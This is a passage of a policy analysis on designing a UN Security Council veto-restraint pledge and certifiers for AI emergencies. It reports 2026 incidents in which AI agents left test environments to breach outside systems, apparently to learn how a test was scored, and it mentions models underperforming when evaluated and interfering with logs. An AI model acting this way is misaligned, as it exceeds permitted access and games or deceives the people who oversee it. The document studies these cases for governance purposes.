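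Reporting laws would not have closed this gap. The EU code gives a company five days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious breach, so the deadline in this case would have been 25 July. California allows 15 days for a "critical safety incident" and New York allows 72 hours, although both require disclosure within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. All these periods begin only when the company knows, or has good reason to believe, that something has happened.

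A host state could also avoid the trigger by claiming that the system was doing what its operators wanted, or that the incident was a test. Under California's law, a model that deceives its developer does not create a critical safety incident if an evaluation was designed to draw out that behaviour. That exemption is sensible for a regulator, but *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI's July attack and the cases Anthropic disclosed all began in tests. A pledge that exempted tests might therefore exempt a real escape. Conversely, a government that has hacked a rival could blame a runaway system, since an accident is less embarrassing than an attack.

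### A threshold of capability or computing power

A model's size or ability would give the earliest warning, before the model does anything harmful. Both American laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. A site with 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass the EU threshold in about three days and the American one in about 29.

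These thresholds help regulators decide which companies to supervise, but they are a poor way to identify an emergency because a model stays above the threshold for as long as it exists. A pledge that relied on one would apply permanently to every leading developer, turning a narrow promise about emergencies into a general one about AI. It would fall almost entirely on the United States and China at first, and later on many others. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon capture hundreds of models.

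Computing power is also hard to measure from outside. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and its electricity use gives some idea of its capacity, but neither shows whether the machines are training one large model or serving millions of customers. A developer that wanted to stay under the threshold could divide the work between sites and dispute how to count it. A group making a virus might use an older, smaller model that was well below the threshold.

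A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely. Governments could agree, for example, that the pledge applies to any model that can copy itself to new machines and keep running without help. But the developer usually runs the test, and it has little reason to look hard for a result that would bring in the Security Council. The model may also distort the test by underperforming when it detects that it is being evaluated, which the EU code includes in its definition of deception. A threshold would work better as a reason to watch a developer closely than as a reason to suspend the veto.

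### Conduct by a government

Conduct is often easier to observe than what happens inside a computer. If guards turn inspectors away from a site, the refusal is usually known the same day. The Council has experience with this kind of evidence. In February 2006 the governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported Iran to the Council over its nuclear programme, and the Council imposed its first sanctions on the programme that December.

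Iran, however, had accepted inspections under a treaty. No treaty limits the training of AI models or gives anyone the right to inspect them, so a conduct trigger would have no breach to respond to. If some states did agree on limits, the trigger would apply only to those that had joined, which would give governments a reason to stay out.

Both sides can also exploit a refusal. A host might admit inspectors but keep them away from the servers that matter. A rival might demand access to all of a company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, expecting any government to refuse because they are the company's most valuable secret. So a refusal is good evidence that a host will not cooperate but weak evidence that it is hiding something dangerous.

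The International Health Regulations, the main treaty on disease outbreaks, treat refusals more leniently. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), if a state declines a WHO offer to help assess an outbreak, the WHO should share what it knows with other states when the size of the risk justifies it. The state loses some control over the information, but its refusal does not establish that there is an emergency.

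### A forecast of imminent harm

Only a forecast trigger addresses the danger directly while there is still time to prevent it. Evans wanted to limit restraint to situations with real immediacy and urgency. The amended health regulations offer useful wording, defining a "pandemic emergency" partly as one that has, "or is at high risk of having", wide geographical spread in several states. "High risk" is a stricter standard than SB 53's "foreseeable and material risk", which a cautious lawyer could find in almost any advanced model.

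The weakness of a trigger based on forecasts is that forecasters may disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control as varying greatly, and a host state could find a respectable scientist to support its view. Its rivals could do the same to justify an alarm that would slow a competitor. The states with the most capable developers would face most of these forecasts.

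Even honest and skilled forecasters would raise many false alarms, because real catastrophes should be rare. Suppose there are 1,000 worrying AI incidents, of which ten would become catastrophes if nobody stepped in. Experts recognise nine of the ten, but they also raise the alarm over 5% of the other 990. That adds about 50 false alarms, so only around 15% of all alarms are real. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the danger is much rarer than the things that look like it. A permanent member that expected five out of six alarms to be false would not keep its promise to withhold its veto for long.

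### Deciding under uncertainty: the four questions in Annex 2

Public health officials have faced this problem for decades. When SARS appeared in 2003, the International Health Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not require governments to report it. Governments rewrote the regulations in 2005, and Annex 2 of the new text combined a short list of diseases with a general test.

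The list names diseases so alarming that a government must always report an unusual case. The long-standing chart, *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, has four of them: smallpox, polio caused by wild-type virus, human influenza from a new subtype, and SARS. For other events that might concern other countries, including those with an unknown cause, officials ask four questions:

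1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making its assessment. This lets officials act on what they can observe before scientists can explain it. Suppose a hospital has twelve patients with severe pneumonia and no laboratory can identify the cause. The government must report it because the impact is serious and the event is unusual, even though nobody knows yet whether the disease passes from person to person.

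The questions carry over to AI fairly easily, and those about seriousness and spread need little change. An event would count as unusual if a system did something its developer could neither explain nor reproduce. The question about travel and trade would become whether other governments are likely to cut network connections, halt chip exports or use force on their own. That question is worth keeping because panic abroad can do a lot of the damage in both fields.

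The Hugging Face attack would probably not count as serious, since the harm was limited and nobody seems to have been hurt. It was certainly unusual, and the software agents could plausibly have spread further, since they had already left one company's test environment and entered another company's systems. Other governments did not look likely to cut connections. Two of the four answers are therefore yes, so under a copy of Annex 2 the United States would have had to notify somebody. That seems right, but it would be absurd for the same two answers to suspend the veto.

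Annex 2 avoids this problem because it covers only what a state must report. A separate, stricter test determines whether there is an international emergency. The 2024 amendments, in force since 19 September 2025 according to the WHO, added a still higher level, the pandemic emergency. An event must meet four criteria to qualify: actual or highly likely spread to several states, more pressure than their health systems can handle, substantial social or economic disruption, and a need for rapid international action.

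An AI pledge should use the same two levels. If an event met a low bar, the host state could be required to inform others, and the matter could go to the Council for discussion, which no permanent member can veto. The promise not to vote against a resolution would need a higher bar. Four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible sets of answers, and eleven of those include at least two yeses. If the rule required a yes on both seriousness and spread, only four would qualify. That rule would also exclude events that were only strange and alarming to foreign governments, as many reported AI events are.

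A low bar for reporting produces early information, but someone still has to decide that the higher bar has been met, and that can take months. In 2014, the WHO declared Ebola an international emergency in August, more than four months after the first reports from Guinea in March. Choosing who decides is a separate problem.

### Testing the triggers on five cases

The incidents of 2026 are useful tests because they were real and alarming but fell well short of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face was the largest. According to Stanciuc, the company's own timeline lists about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test's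 scoring worked. Both companies are headquartered in the United States, so it is debatable whether the attack crossed a border in the sense that matters to the Council.

The Indian Express reported that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website in June and accessed both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the intrusion to reporters in New York on 23 September.

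Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during tests. It disclosed three of them on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest dated back to April, about three months before the public heard about it. One of the incidents affected 15 systems. No account of these incidents, at any of the companies, mentions deaths or injuries.

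The other two cases in the table are hypothetical. In one, a small group uses an AI model to make a contagious virus and releases it. In the other, a third state (a host that is not a permanent member) lets a company train a model that an international agreement prohibits, and turns inspectors away. No such agreement exists today. For the test, "harm" means the California and New York figures, the computing threshold is 10^26 operations, and a forecast counts only if independent experts expect large-scale harm across borders very soon.

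| Case | Harm already done | System beyond control across a border | Computing threshold | Government conduct | Forecast of imminent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | No | Arguable | Probably, before the attack began | No | Unlikely |
| Australian government website | No | Yes | Probably, before the intrusion | No | No |
| Breaches that Anthropic disclosed | No | Only where a breach crossed a border | Probably, before the breaches | No | No |
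| Hypothetical virus release | Yes, but late | No, because the model obeyed its users | Perhaps not, if the model was small | Only if a government obstructs investigators | Yes, once the virus is spreading |
| Hypothetical prohibited training run | No | No | Yes, if anyone can measure it | Yes | Experts would disagree |

A good trigger for a veto pledge should not apply to any of the three real incidents, because the companies involved could deal with them and nobody needed the Council to order anything. The harm trigger does well by that standard, but it would apply far too late in the virus case. The computing threshold does worst, because it was probably met in all three real incidents before anything had gone wrong, and it might not cover the virus case at all.

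The Australian intrusion fully meets the criterion in the loss-of-control column, but suspending the veto because an agent had read some government files would be hard to defend. Crossing a border is weak evidence that a system is dangerous, since most of the internet crosses borders. The virus, which might be the worst of the five cases, does not meet the criterion. An event trigger therefore needs to cover more than one kind of event and include a separate test of how much harm is likely.

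The real incidents may deserve attention even though they do not meet the trigger. The EU code's term for them is "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses are probably the best warning anyone will get. They warrant investigation and discussion, but the Council can discuss them without a veto pledge.

### A sample clause

No trigger works alone, but some can make up for each other's weaknesses. The illustrative clause below combines a short list of events with tests of whether the danger crosses borders and whether the host state is coping.

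> This declaration applies when there are reasonable grounds to believe that all three of the following conditions hold. First, one of these events has happened or is imminent: (a) an AI system is acting outside its operator's control, and the operator has not stopped it within 72 hours of learning of this; (b) someone has used an AI system to make or release a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon; or (c) an AI system has caused, or helped someone to cause, the failure of power, water, hospital or communication services in more than one state. Second, the event is causing, or is at high risk of causing, death or serious injury on a large scale in more than one state. Third, the host state is unable or unwilling to contain the danger. Signatories will treat a refusal to admit technical inspectors as evidence of unwillingness. They need not establish fault or show exactly how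 an AI system contributed.

Most of this clause is borrowed from existing texts. The loss-of-control event is based on the International AI Safety Report's definition, with a time limit added. The weapons event follows SB 53, and the essential-services event extends the most urgent category in the EU code. The phrase "at high risk of" comes from the health regulations. Like Annex 2 of those regulations, the clause combines a list with a test, but here an event on the list must always pass the test as well.

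Condition (c) could filter out most false alarms. In the earlier example of nine real alarms and 50 false ones, suppose the host cannot or will not contain the danger in 80% of the real cases but in only 10% of the false ones, where there is usually little to contain. About seven real emergencies and five false alarms would remain, so the share of alarms that are real would rise from about 15% to almost 60%. In the other two real cases, the host would deal with the danger itself. The improvement would be smaller if hosts often refused to cooperate because they thought an alarm was false, which they might well do.

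The phrase "unable or unwilling" could cause trouble because of its history. The Rome Statute uses similar words for states that fail to prosecute atrocity crimes, but the United States also used the idea in 2014 to justify air strikes in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Many governments reject it as a basis for force. A drafter who wants China or Russia to consider the proposal might prefer "the host state is not containing the danger", which describes a fact without judging the government.

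Whatever wording the drafter chooses, the condition will fall more heavily on weaker states. A large country with a big technical agency can always claim that the situation is under control, and outsiders will struggle for some time to prove otherwise. A small country that hosts a foreign company's data centre may have to admit immediately that it does not know how the system works.

The clause produces sensible results in four of the five cases in the table. The three real incidents fail condition (b), because large-scale death or injury was never likely. The virus release meets all three conditions once the virus threatens a second country, because somebody has used AI to make a weapon, many people are at risk, and the host state can't contain the danger by switching off the model.

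However, the clause would wrongly cover some ordinary acts of war. Suppose a government at war uses AI software to choose targets in its enemy's electricity network. The power cut spreads to a neighbouring country, and hundreds of hospital patients die in the two countries. This meets every condition, because an AI system has helped to cause the failure of essential services in more than one state, people have died on a large scale, and the host state is unwilling to stop. But this is an armed attack that happens to involve software, and the same attack planned with paper maps would fall outside the pledge. Since armies now use AI for many tasks, a permanent member would soon see the clause as a promise about war in general and refuse to sign it.

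The obvious fix is to exclude a state's deliberate acts in an armed conflict, which would leave any war crimes to the atrocity pledges. But a government that lost control of a military AI system during a war could then avoid the trigger by claiming that everything the system did was intentional. Some governments would rather take responsibility for an attack than admit that they had lost control of their weapons. The drafter could narrow this loophole by applying the exclusion only while the state can show that it can stop the system. That would be hard to prove during a war, which is a reason to put the burden of proof on the state.

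The clause does not cover the prohibited training run. The third state has broken an agreement and turned inspectors away, which is good evidence of unwillingness under condition (c), but none of the listed events has happened. A resolution's sponsors would have to argue that loss of control is imminent, and experts would disagree about that until the system was finished and running, after the best moment to stop it had passed.

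A drafter could add a fourth event, "a state has allowed the training of an AI system in breach of a limit that it has accepted". The addition would have no effect until governments agree on such a limit, and condition (b) would still require a high risk of large-scale harm, which the experts dispute. Dropping condition (b) for this event would avoid that dispute, but the pledge would then cover breaches that might not be dangerous. For now it is probably better to accept the gap and leave prohibited training to whatever agreement prohibits it. That agreement would need its own inspectors and its own way of bringing breaches to the Council.

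## Choosing who certifies an AI emergency

A trigger has no effect until a person or body, the certifier, declares that an event meets it. The atrocity pledges of 2015 have no certifier, which helped them win support. Jeangène Vilmer reports that the lack of an activation mechanism in the ACT code reassured the British and French governments, because each could judge for itself when its promise applied. He also thinks that such vagueness invites endless arguments about interpretation and, eventually, inaction.

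An AI pledge needs a certifier more than the atrocity pledges do, because the host state and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

A good certifier would be independent of the permanent members, understand AI, have access to the evidence and reach a view within days. No existing body meets all four criteria. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Candidate | Independence | Expertise | Access to evidence | Speed |
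|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each permanent member, for itself | None if it is the host or the host's ally | High in the United States and China | Good at home, patchy abroad | Hours |
| Secretary-General | Moderate, because any permanent member can block the appointment | Little in-house | Only what governments hand over | Days |
| General Assembly vote | No state controls it, but allies vote together | None of its own | None of its own | About a week |
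| UN scientific panel on AI | Fairly high | High | Existing research | One report a year |
| National AI security institutes, jointly | Low to moderate, because each works for a government | Very high | Good where companies cooperate | Days to weeks |
| New inspectorate | High, if governments design it well | High, once it has staff | Whatever its founding agreement allows | Days, after years of setting up |

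### Governments, the Secretary-General and the General Assembly

Self-certification, the ACT code's method, takes only hours, and nobody can veto it. The American and Chinese governments also probably know more about advanced AI systems than any UN body does. But self-certification lets the host state judge its own case. If a system escaped from an American company, the US government could announce that engineers had the problem under control and that its promise therefore did not apply. It might even believe this, and other governments would have no independent finding to dispute it with.

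France wanted someone outside the Security Council to decide when veto restraint should apply. In 2013 its foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, proposed in *France Calls for Major Powers to Voluntarily Limit Their UN Veto* that at least fifty member states could ask the Secretary-General to determine the nature of a crime. The restraint would apply as soon as the Secretary-General had answered. French officials kept adjusting the idea. In a version published by UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, the Secretary-General could also act alone or at the request of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. *The veto is neither a right nor a privilege*, a Gulf News article setting out the French position, raises the option of consulting the UN's special advisers on genocide and the responsibility to protect, and calls for the fifty states to reflect the UN's diversity.

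Fifty states are about a quarter of the UN's members. Without a rule on diversity, a single region could supply all fifty, since the African group has 54 members. Evans suggested requiring at least five from each of the UN's five regional groups, and that rule would work just as well for AI. It would screen out requests that stem from private feuds, but not honest mistakes. Fifty signatures show that many governments are worried, which is a reason to open an investigation, but most of those governments would know little about the AI system beyond what they had read in the news.

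Russia objected to the Secretary-General's role in the plan. At a ministerial meeting in September 2014, its representative asked sceptically how Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, would determine what qualified as a mass atrocity, according to Firstpost's *Security Council urged to spare veto in matters involving genocides* (2014). The representative added that the veto had repeatedly protected the Council from "doubtful undertakings". The question was fair, and it would be even fairer about AI, because a Secretary-General can consult the UN's human rights investigators about a massacre but has no comparable staff to examine a runaway model.

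Evans wanted the French plan to succeed but doubted that the Secretary-General should certify mass atrocities. The Secretary-General often has to mediate between the governments concerned, and a quasi-judicial ruling against one of them would make that harder. He preferred to have the Secretary-General relay other people's findings.

The permanent members can also block a Secretary-General's appointment or reappointment, because the General Assembly appoints on the Council's recommendation, which any of the five can veto. Security Council Report notes two such vetoes, both cast in private meetings and later acknowledged. The Soviet Union cast one in March 1953, and the United States cast the other in November 1996, denying Boutros Boutros-Ghali a second term. A Secretary-General who hopes for reappointment therefore has a reason not to certify an emergency on a permanent member's territory.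 A single, non-renewable term would remove most of that pressure, but the permanent members could still veto candidates, including those to succeed António Guterres, whose second term ends on 31 December 2026.

Even a forceful warning from the Secretary-General may change few votes by itself. On 6 December 2023, Guterres invoked Article 99 of the Charter, which lets the Secretary-General bring threats to peace to the Council's attention, over the war in Gaza. Two days later the United States vetoed a draft demanding a ceasefire, although thirteen members supported it. The United States had not promised to tie its vote to his warning, so a formal certificate issued under a veto-restraint pledge might have more effect.

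A General Assembly vote would carry more weight, and the Assembly can move quickly. Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine on 25 February 2022, and on 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5 in an emergency session to deplore the invasion. But everyone could see that invasion on television. If delegates had to decide whether an AI system was out of control, many would vote with their allies.

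Evans lists a two-thirds majority of the Assembly among the earlier suggestions for certifying atrocities. That majority could be hard to reach for AI. The draft on civilian AI governance that an Assembly committee approved in November 2026 won 58% of the votes cast for or against it. Evans also mentions certification by the International Court of Justice but rejects it as far too slow.

### The technical bodies

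The UN already has a body of AI experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but its mandate is badly suited to emergencies. Under the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (26 August 2025), the panel's job is to write assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". It delivers these in one summary report a year, which may not prescribe policy, and can add thematic briefs if it thinks them necessary. The resolution limits the panel to non-military AI and gives it no power to enter a site, demand documents or question a company. The panel therefore could not investigate an escaped military system, and in a civilian case it would have to wait for others to produce the evidence.

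The membership of the UN's Scientific Panel on AI is better suited to certifying an emergency than its powers are. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two can come from the same country or employer, and none can be UN staff. They must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. Inquirer reports that the UN selected them from more than 2,600 candidates. The nominees came from rival states, including Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

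The United States nevertheless rejects the panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the American delegation asked for a recorded vote on the members' appointment on 12 February 2026 and lost 117 to 2. Its representative said that Washington would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained about how the UN had chosen the members. Since the United States already objects to the panel summarizing research each year, it would be very unlikely to accept the same people's ruling on an American company. The Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms at its session beginning in September 2027.

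The panel might work in a smaller role. Before any emergency, it could use a thematic brief to describe what evidence would show that a system was beyond its operator's control. Certifiers would then have a standard written without a particular country in mind.

National AI security institutes come closest to having the right skills. Britain's, founded in 2023, tests leading companies' models, often before their release. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of such bodies. The founders included the United States, France, Japan and Kenya but not China or Russia, so Beijing would probably see a joint finding by the network as the opinion of the United States and its friends. Adding a Chinese institution would increase the finding's credibility more than adding several more Western ones.

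The institutes also depend on their governments for money and often on companies' goodwill for access. An American institute would be in an awkward position if it had to certify an emergency at an American company. A sensible rule would bar the host country's institute from the decision but ask it to share what it knows.

A new inspectorate could avoid many of these problems, but it would need an agreement that nobody has negotiated. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, offers a model for its powers. Any member can request a short-notice inspection on another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty body's executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it. Under an arrangement called managed access, the host can shield equipment unrelated to the allegation. For AI, managed access might let inspectors see server logs and records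 of shutdown attempts without copying the model's weights.

No government has ever requested one of these inspections, however, perhaps because each fears that others would request one in return. An AI inspectorate could likewise have strong powers that no government dares to use. Building one would also take years. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was not established until July 1957.

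Guterres seems to want something like an inspectorate. On 24 November 2026, he called on the Security Council to support common methods for evaluating and verifying AI risks, and a framework backed by "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Council would be free to ignore such a body's findings unless its members had promised not to.

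### How health and nuclear certifiers have performed

The WHO's director-general alone decides whether to declare an international health emergency, after hearing a committee of outside experts. No government has a vote, so none can formally block a declaration, but the decision can still be slow. Internal emails that journalists later obtained show that WHO officials worried about angering the affected governments and hurting their economies before the organization declared the Ebola emergency on 8 August 2014.

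The WHO's emergency committee on COVID-19 first met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly over whether to declare an emergency, though its members had largely the same evidence, most of it from China. They found the yes-or-no choice too stark and suggested that the WHO create an intermediate level of alert. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, when it knew of fewer than 100 cases outside China. An AI certifier should have an intermediate level from the start, because its early evidence would probably be at least as thin.

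A single decision-maker can break a deadlock. In July 2022 the WHO's director-general declared an emergency over mpox even though most of his committee advised against it. But the WHO relies on governments for its budget, and the United States, long its largest donor, left in January 2026. A host state that dislikes a certifier's findings can therefore hurt it by withdrawing funding, without casting a vote in the Security Council.

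The IAEA separates fact-finding from judgement. Its inspectors report what they find, and a board of 35 governments, none of which has a veto, decides what to do about it. This process was slow in Iran's case. An exile group exposed a secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, but the board did not find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement until 24 September 2005. The vote was 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions, including China and Russia. On 4 February 2006 the board reported Iran to the Council by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions, and this time China and Russia voted in favour. The delay had allowed the great powers to reach agreement, and the Council's sanctions vote that December was unanimous.

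The agreement did not last. On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach, but by only 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China and Russia voted against. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Inspectors have been unable to verify the status of Iran's enriched uranium since the Israeli and American strikes that month, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the board sent Iran's case to the Council again on 10 September 2026, its first such referral in 20 years.

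The board's decisions of 2006 and 2025 were equally valid under the agency's rules, although support fell from 77% of members to 54%. For a veto pledge, political support matters more than legal validity, because a certificate puts pressure on a permanent member mainly by making its denial of an emergency look dishonest. That is hard to do if the same government has already voted against the certificate for reasons its allies accept. This is an argument for leaving the finding to experts alone, even though governments could then complain that nobody had consulted them.

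### Keeping the certifier out of the veto's reach

The Security Council has often created its own investigators, usually for a year at a time. Any permanent member can therefore end their work by vetoing the renewal.

| Date | Body that needed renewal | For, against, abstaining | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Syria chemical weapons investigation | 11, 2, 2 | Russia |
| 16 November 2017 | The same | 11, 2, 2 | Russia |
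| 17 November 2017 | The same, for 30 days only | 12, 2, 1 | Russia |
| 28 March 2024 | North Korea sanctions panel | 13, 1, 1 | Russia |
| 17 September 2026 | Iran sanctions panel | 11, 2, 2 | China and Russia |

The Syrian case is the most discouraging, because Russia had helped to create the body that it later ended. In August 2015 the Council unanimously set up a joint investigation with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The investigators blamed Islamic State for some attacks and the Syrian government for others. Russia first vetoed an extension of the investigation shortly before the investigators were due to report on the sarin attack of April 2017 at Khan Shaykhun. Two days after the veto, they held the Syrian government responsible for that attack, and in November Russia vetoed two more attempts to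 extend the investigation. Russia complained, among other things, that the investigators had never visited the site, which they had judged too dangerous.

Russia gave a similar reason for ending the North Korea panel, claiming that the panel's experts no longer carried out their obligations, according to Security Council Report (2024). The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* describes how Russia had also wanted the sanctions themselves to require yearly renewal, which the United States refused. The panel's subject had become awkward for Moscow because Western governments accused Russia of using North Korean missiles in Ukraine. A body that certifies AI emergencies should expect the same treatment if it might have to investigate a permanent member.

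The Iran panel never began investigating. The restored UN sanctions authorised it in September 2025, but China and Russia rejected all eight experts the UN Secretariat proposed in April 2026, The National reports. The committee the panel was meant to serve also had no chair, because Council members had still not agreed who should lead such bodies. The panel's mandate had only nine days left at the time of the veto, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

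Russia argued that the sanctions had already expired, so there was nothing to monitor. In the Assembly debate that followed, China blamed the impasse on the United States for leaving the 2015 nuclear deal and then bombing Iran, as Global Issues reported. Neither argument had much to do with the experts' competence. A dispute over chip exports or Taiwan could similarly block an AI certifier.

A longer mandate would not guarantee that the certifier could do its work. The Iran sanctions committee, unlike its panel, has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. The committee still exists, but it has no chair and so can't do any work. A drafter therefore has to protect the certifier's appointments and funding as well as its existence.

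The safest course is to keep the Council out of all three. After the Syrian investigation ended, the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Russia opposed the change but could not veto it, and the organisation's investigators have since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. When the North Korea panel closed, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed their own monitoring team. Gulf News mentions a similar team as an option for Iran. Such teams are quick to set up and safe from the veto, but they include only one side of the dispute, so they are unlikely to persuade the other.

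Because an AI pledge is a political promise, its signatories can name any certifier without a Council resolution or a treaty. They could appoint a dozen experts from different regions to a standing roster, pay for several years' work in advance and let the members fill vacancies themselves. The experts would have no legal right to enter any site, but governments could start with this roster while debating an inspectorate.

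The declaration could also remove the incentive to sabotage the certifier. It could say, "If a signatory disables the certifier by withholding appointments, money or a renewal, that signatory will treat a request from fifty states as sufficient." A government could still break this promise, but it would have to do so openly.

### One certifier or two

Certifiers would face the same problem with false alarms as forecasters do. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 of 40 alerts are real, and that a certifier recognises 90% of the real ones and wrongly passes 10% of the rest. On average, it would certify 1.8 real emergencies and 3.8 false ones, so only about 32% of its certificates would be right.

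Adding a second certifier with the same skill changes the results a great deal if the two make their mistakes independently. If both must agree, the chance of passing a false alert falls from 10% to 1%, but the chance of recognising a real one also falls, from 90% to 81%. If either one's approval is enough, the chance of recognising a real alert rises to 99%, but the chance of passing a false one rises to 19%.

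| Rule | Certificates issued, on average | Share that are right | Real emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certifier | 5.6 | 32% | 10% |
| Two must agree | 2.0 | 81% | 19% |
| Either is enough | 9.2 | 22% | 1% |

The Council can still act in the 19% of real emergencies that go uncertified, though the permanent members remain free to veto, as they are today. But when a certificate is false, a government would be expected to hold back its veto over a danger that doesn't exist, and a few such cases could end the pledge. So it makes sense to require both certifiers to agree before the pledge applies, and to let either of them bring the matter to the Council for discussion, where a false alarm does much less harm.

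The figure of 81% depends heavily on the two certifiers making errors independently, which they don't do if they share evidence. Suppose a developer's logs are misleading because somebody altered them or the AI system interfered with the recording. Two certifiers who rely on those logs will make the same mistake, however honest and skilled they are. If they always err together, the second adds nothing and the share of correct certificates drops back to 32%.

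Even if only half of each certifier's mistakes come from a shared source, about 1.9 of the 38 false alerts pass both for that reason and another 0.1 by coincidence, so only about 46% of certificates are right. Guterres praised the scientific panel in November for giving all countries the same evidence. Shared evidence is useful for negotiating rules, but two certifiers need to gather at least some of their evidence separately.

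One group of experts could start with the company, its logs and its engineers. A second group could start outside the company, with hospital records, traffic between networks, reports from cloud providers in other countries and victims' accounts. Each group should write down its conclusions before the two compare them, because experts who confer early tend to converge. The groups should also have different funders and preferably draw on different national institutes.

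Evans's double trigger for atrocities would require a certificate from the office of the UN's special advisers and a signed statement from fifty states. These two checks are not independent, because most of those states would probably base their view on what the advisers had told them. The signatures would show whether concern is widespread, which is worth knowing, but they would do very little to catch the advisers' errors.

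### A certification procedure

The steps below are an illustration for emergencies that develop over days or weeks. They assume that the pledge names two certifiers in advance and that each has separate evidence.

1. **Request.** Fifty states, with at least five from each regional group, ask for certification and describe the event. The host state can also ask on its own. The Secretary-General forwards the request within 12 hours and offers no opinion on it.
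2. **Access.** The certifiers ask the host and the developer for logs, records of shutdown attempts, interviews with engineers and a site visit. The host has 24 hours to reply. It may shield model weights and unrelated military work.
3. **Provisional finding.** Within 72 hours of the request, either certifier may report reasonable grounds to believe that the event meets the trigger. The Council then discusses it, and all states should preserve relevant records. The promise about voting does not yet apply.
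4. **Full finding.** Within seven days of the request, each certifier reaches its own conclusion. If both find that the event meets the trigger, the pledge applies.
5. **Publication.** The certifiers publish their findings the same day, with their reasons, their level of confidence, any dissent and the host's reply. They leave out details that would help somebody copy a weapon or an attack.
6. **Expiry.** The certificate lapses after 30 days unless both certifiers renew it. They withdraw it earlier if the danger has passed.

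Seven days is an uncomfortable compromise. If infections double every five days, they multiply by about 2.6 in a week. With much less time, though, the certifiers could only repeat what the developer told them. The host can shorten the wait by inviting the certifiers in at once, and certifying an epidemic that is already filling hospitals in several countries should not take the full week.

A permanent member could not use its veto to keep a provisional finding off the agenda, because that question is procedural. When China and Russia voted against holding a Council meeting on the Iran sanctions, the United Nations record shows that it went ahead by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Expiry should also reassure reluctant governments that a certificate won't become permanent. The certifiers must control renewal themselves, or it would depend on votes like the annual ones that ended the sanctions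 panels.

The host state may refuse access. If hosts refused in 60% of real emergencies and 20% of false alarms, the 40 alerts would include, on average, 1.2 real ones and 7.6 false ones in which the host refused. A refusal would therefore raise the chance that an alert is real from 5% to about 14%, which is high enough to justify further investigation but far too low to justify a certificate.

The certifiers should therefore continue under the same deadlines, using evidence from outside the host state. Under the sample clause, a refusal is relevant only to whether the host is containing the danger, so they would still need separate evidence for the other two conditions. The declaration should also say that a host that keeps the certifiers out, and any permanent member that supports its refusal, may not later reject the finding on the grounds that nobody visited the site.

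## What the permanent members would promise

Once the certifiers issue a certificate, each signatory must keep its promise. The simplest promise, taken from the ACT code, would be not to vote against a credible draft resolution. Under that wording, a government could still abstain, decide that a draft is not credible, or dispute which measures it had in mind when it signed.

### Abstentions and threats

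A government that abstains has kept its promise, but the sponsors still need nine votes. If all five permanent members abstained, nine of the ten elected members would have to vote in favour, so two doubtful elected members could defeat the draft. The ACT Group's *Explanatory Note on a Code of Conduct regarding Security Council action* (2015) makes clear that the ACT code's broader promise of support is partly a response to this problem.

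An AI pledge could go further and commit the permanent members to vote in favour, but fewer of them would probably sign it. Abstaining lets a government accept a resolution without endorsing it, and the resolution still binds that government.

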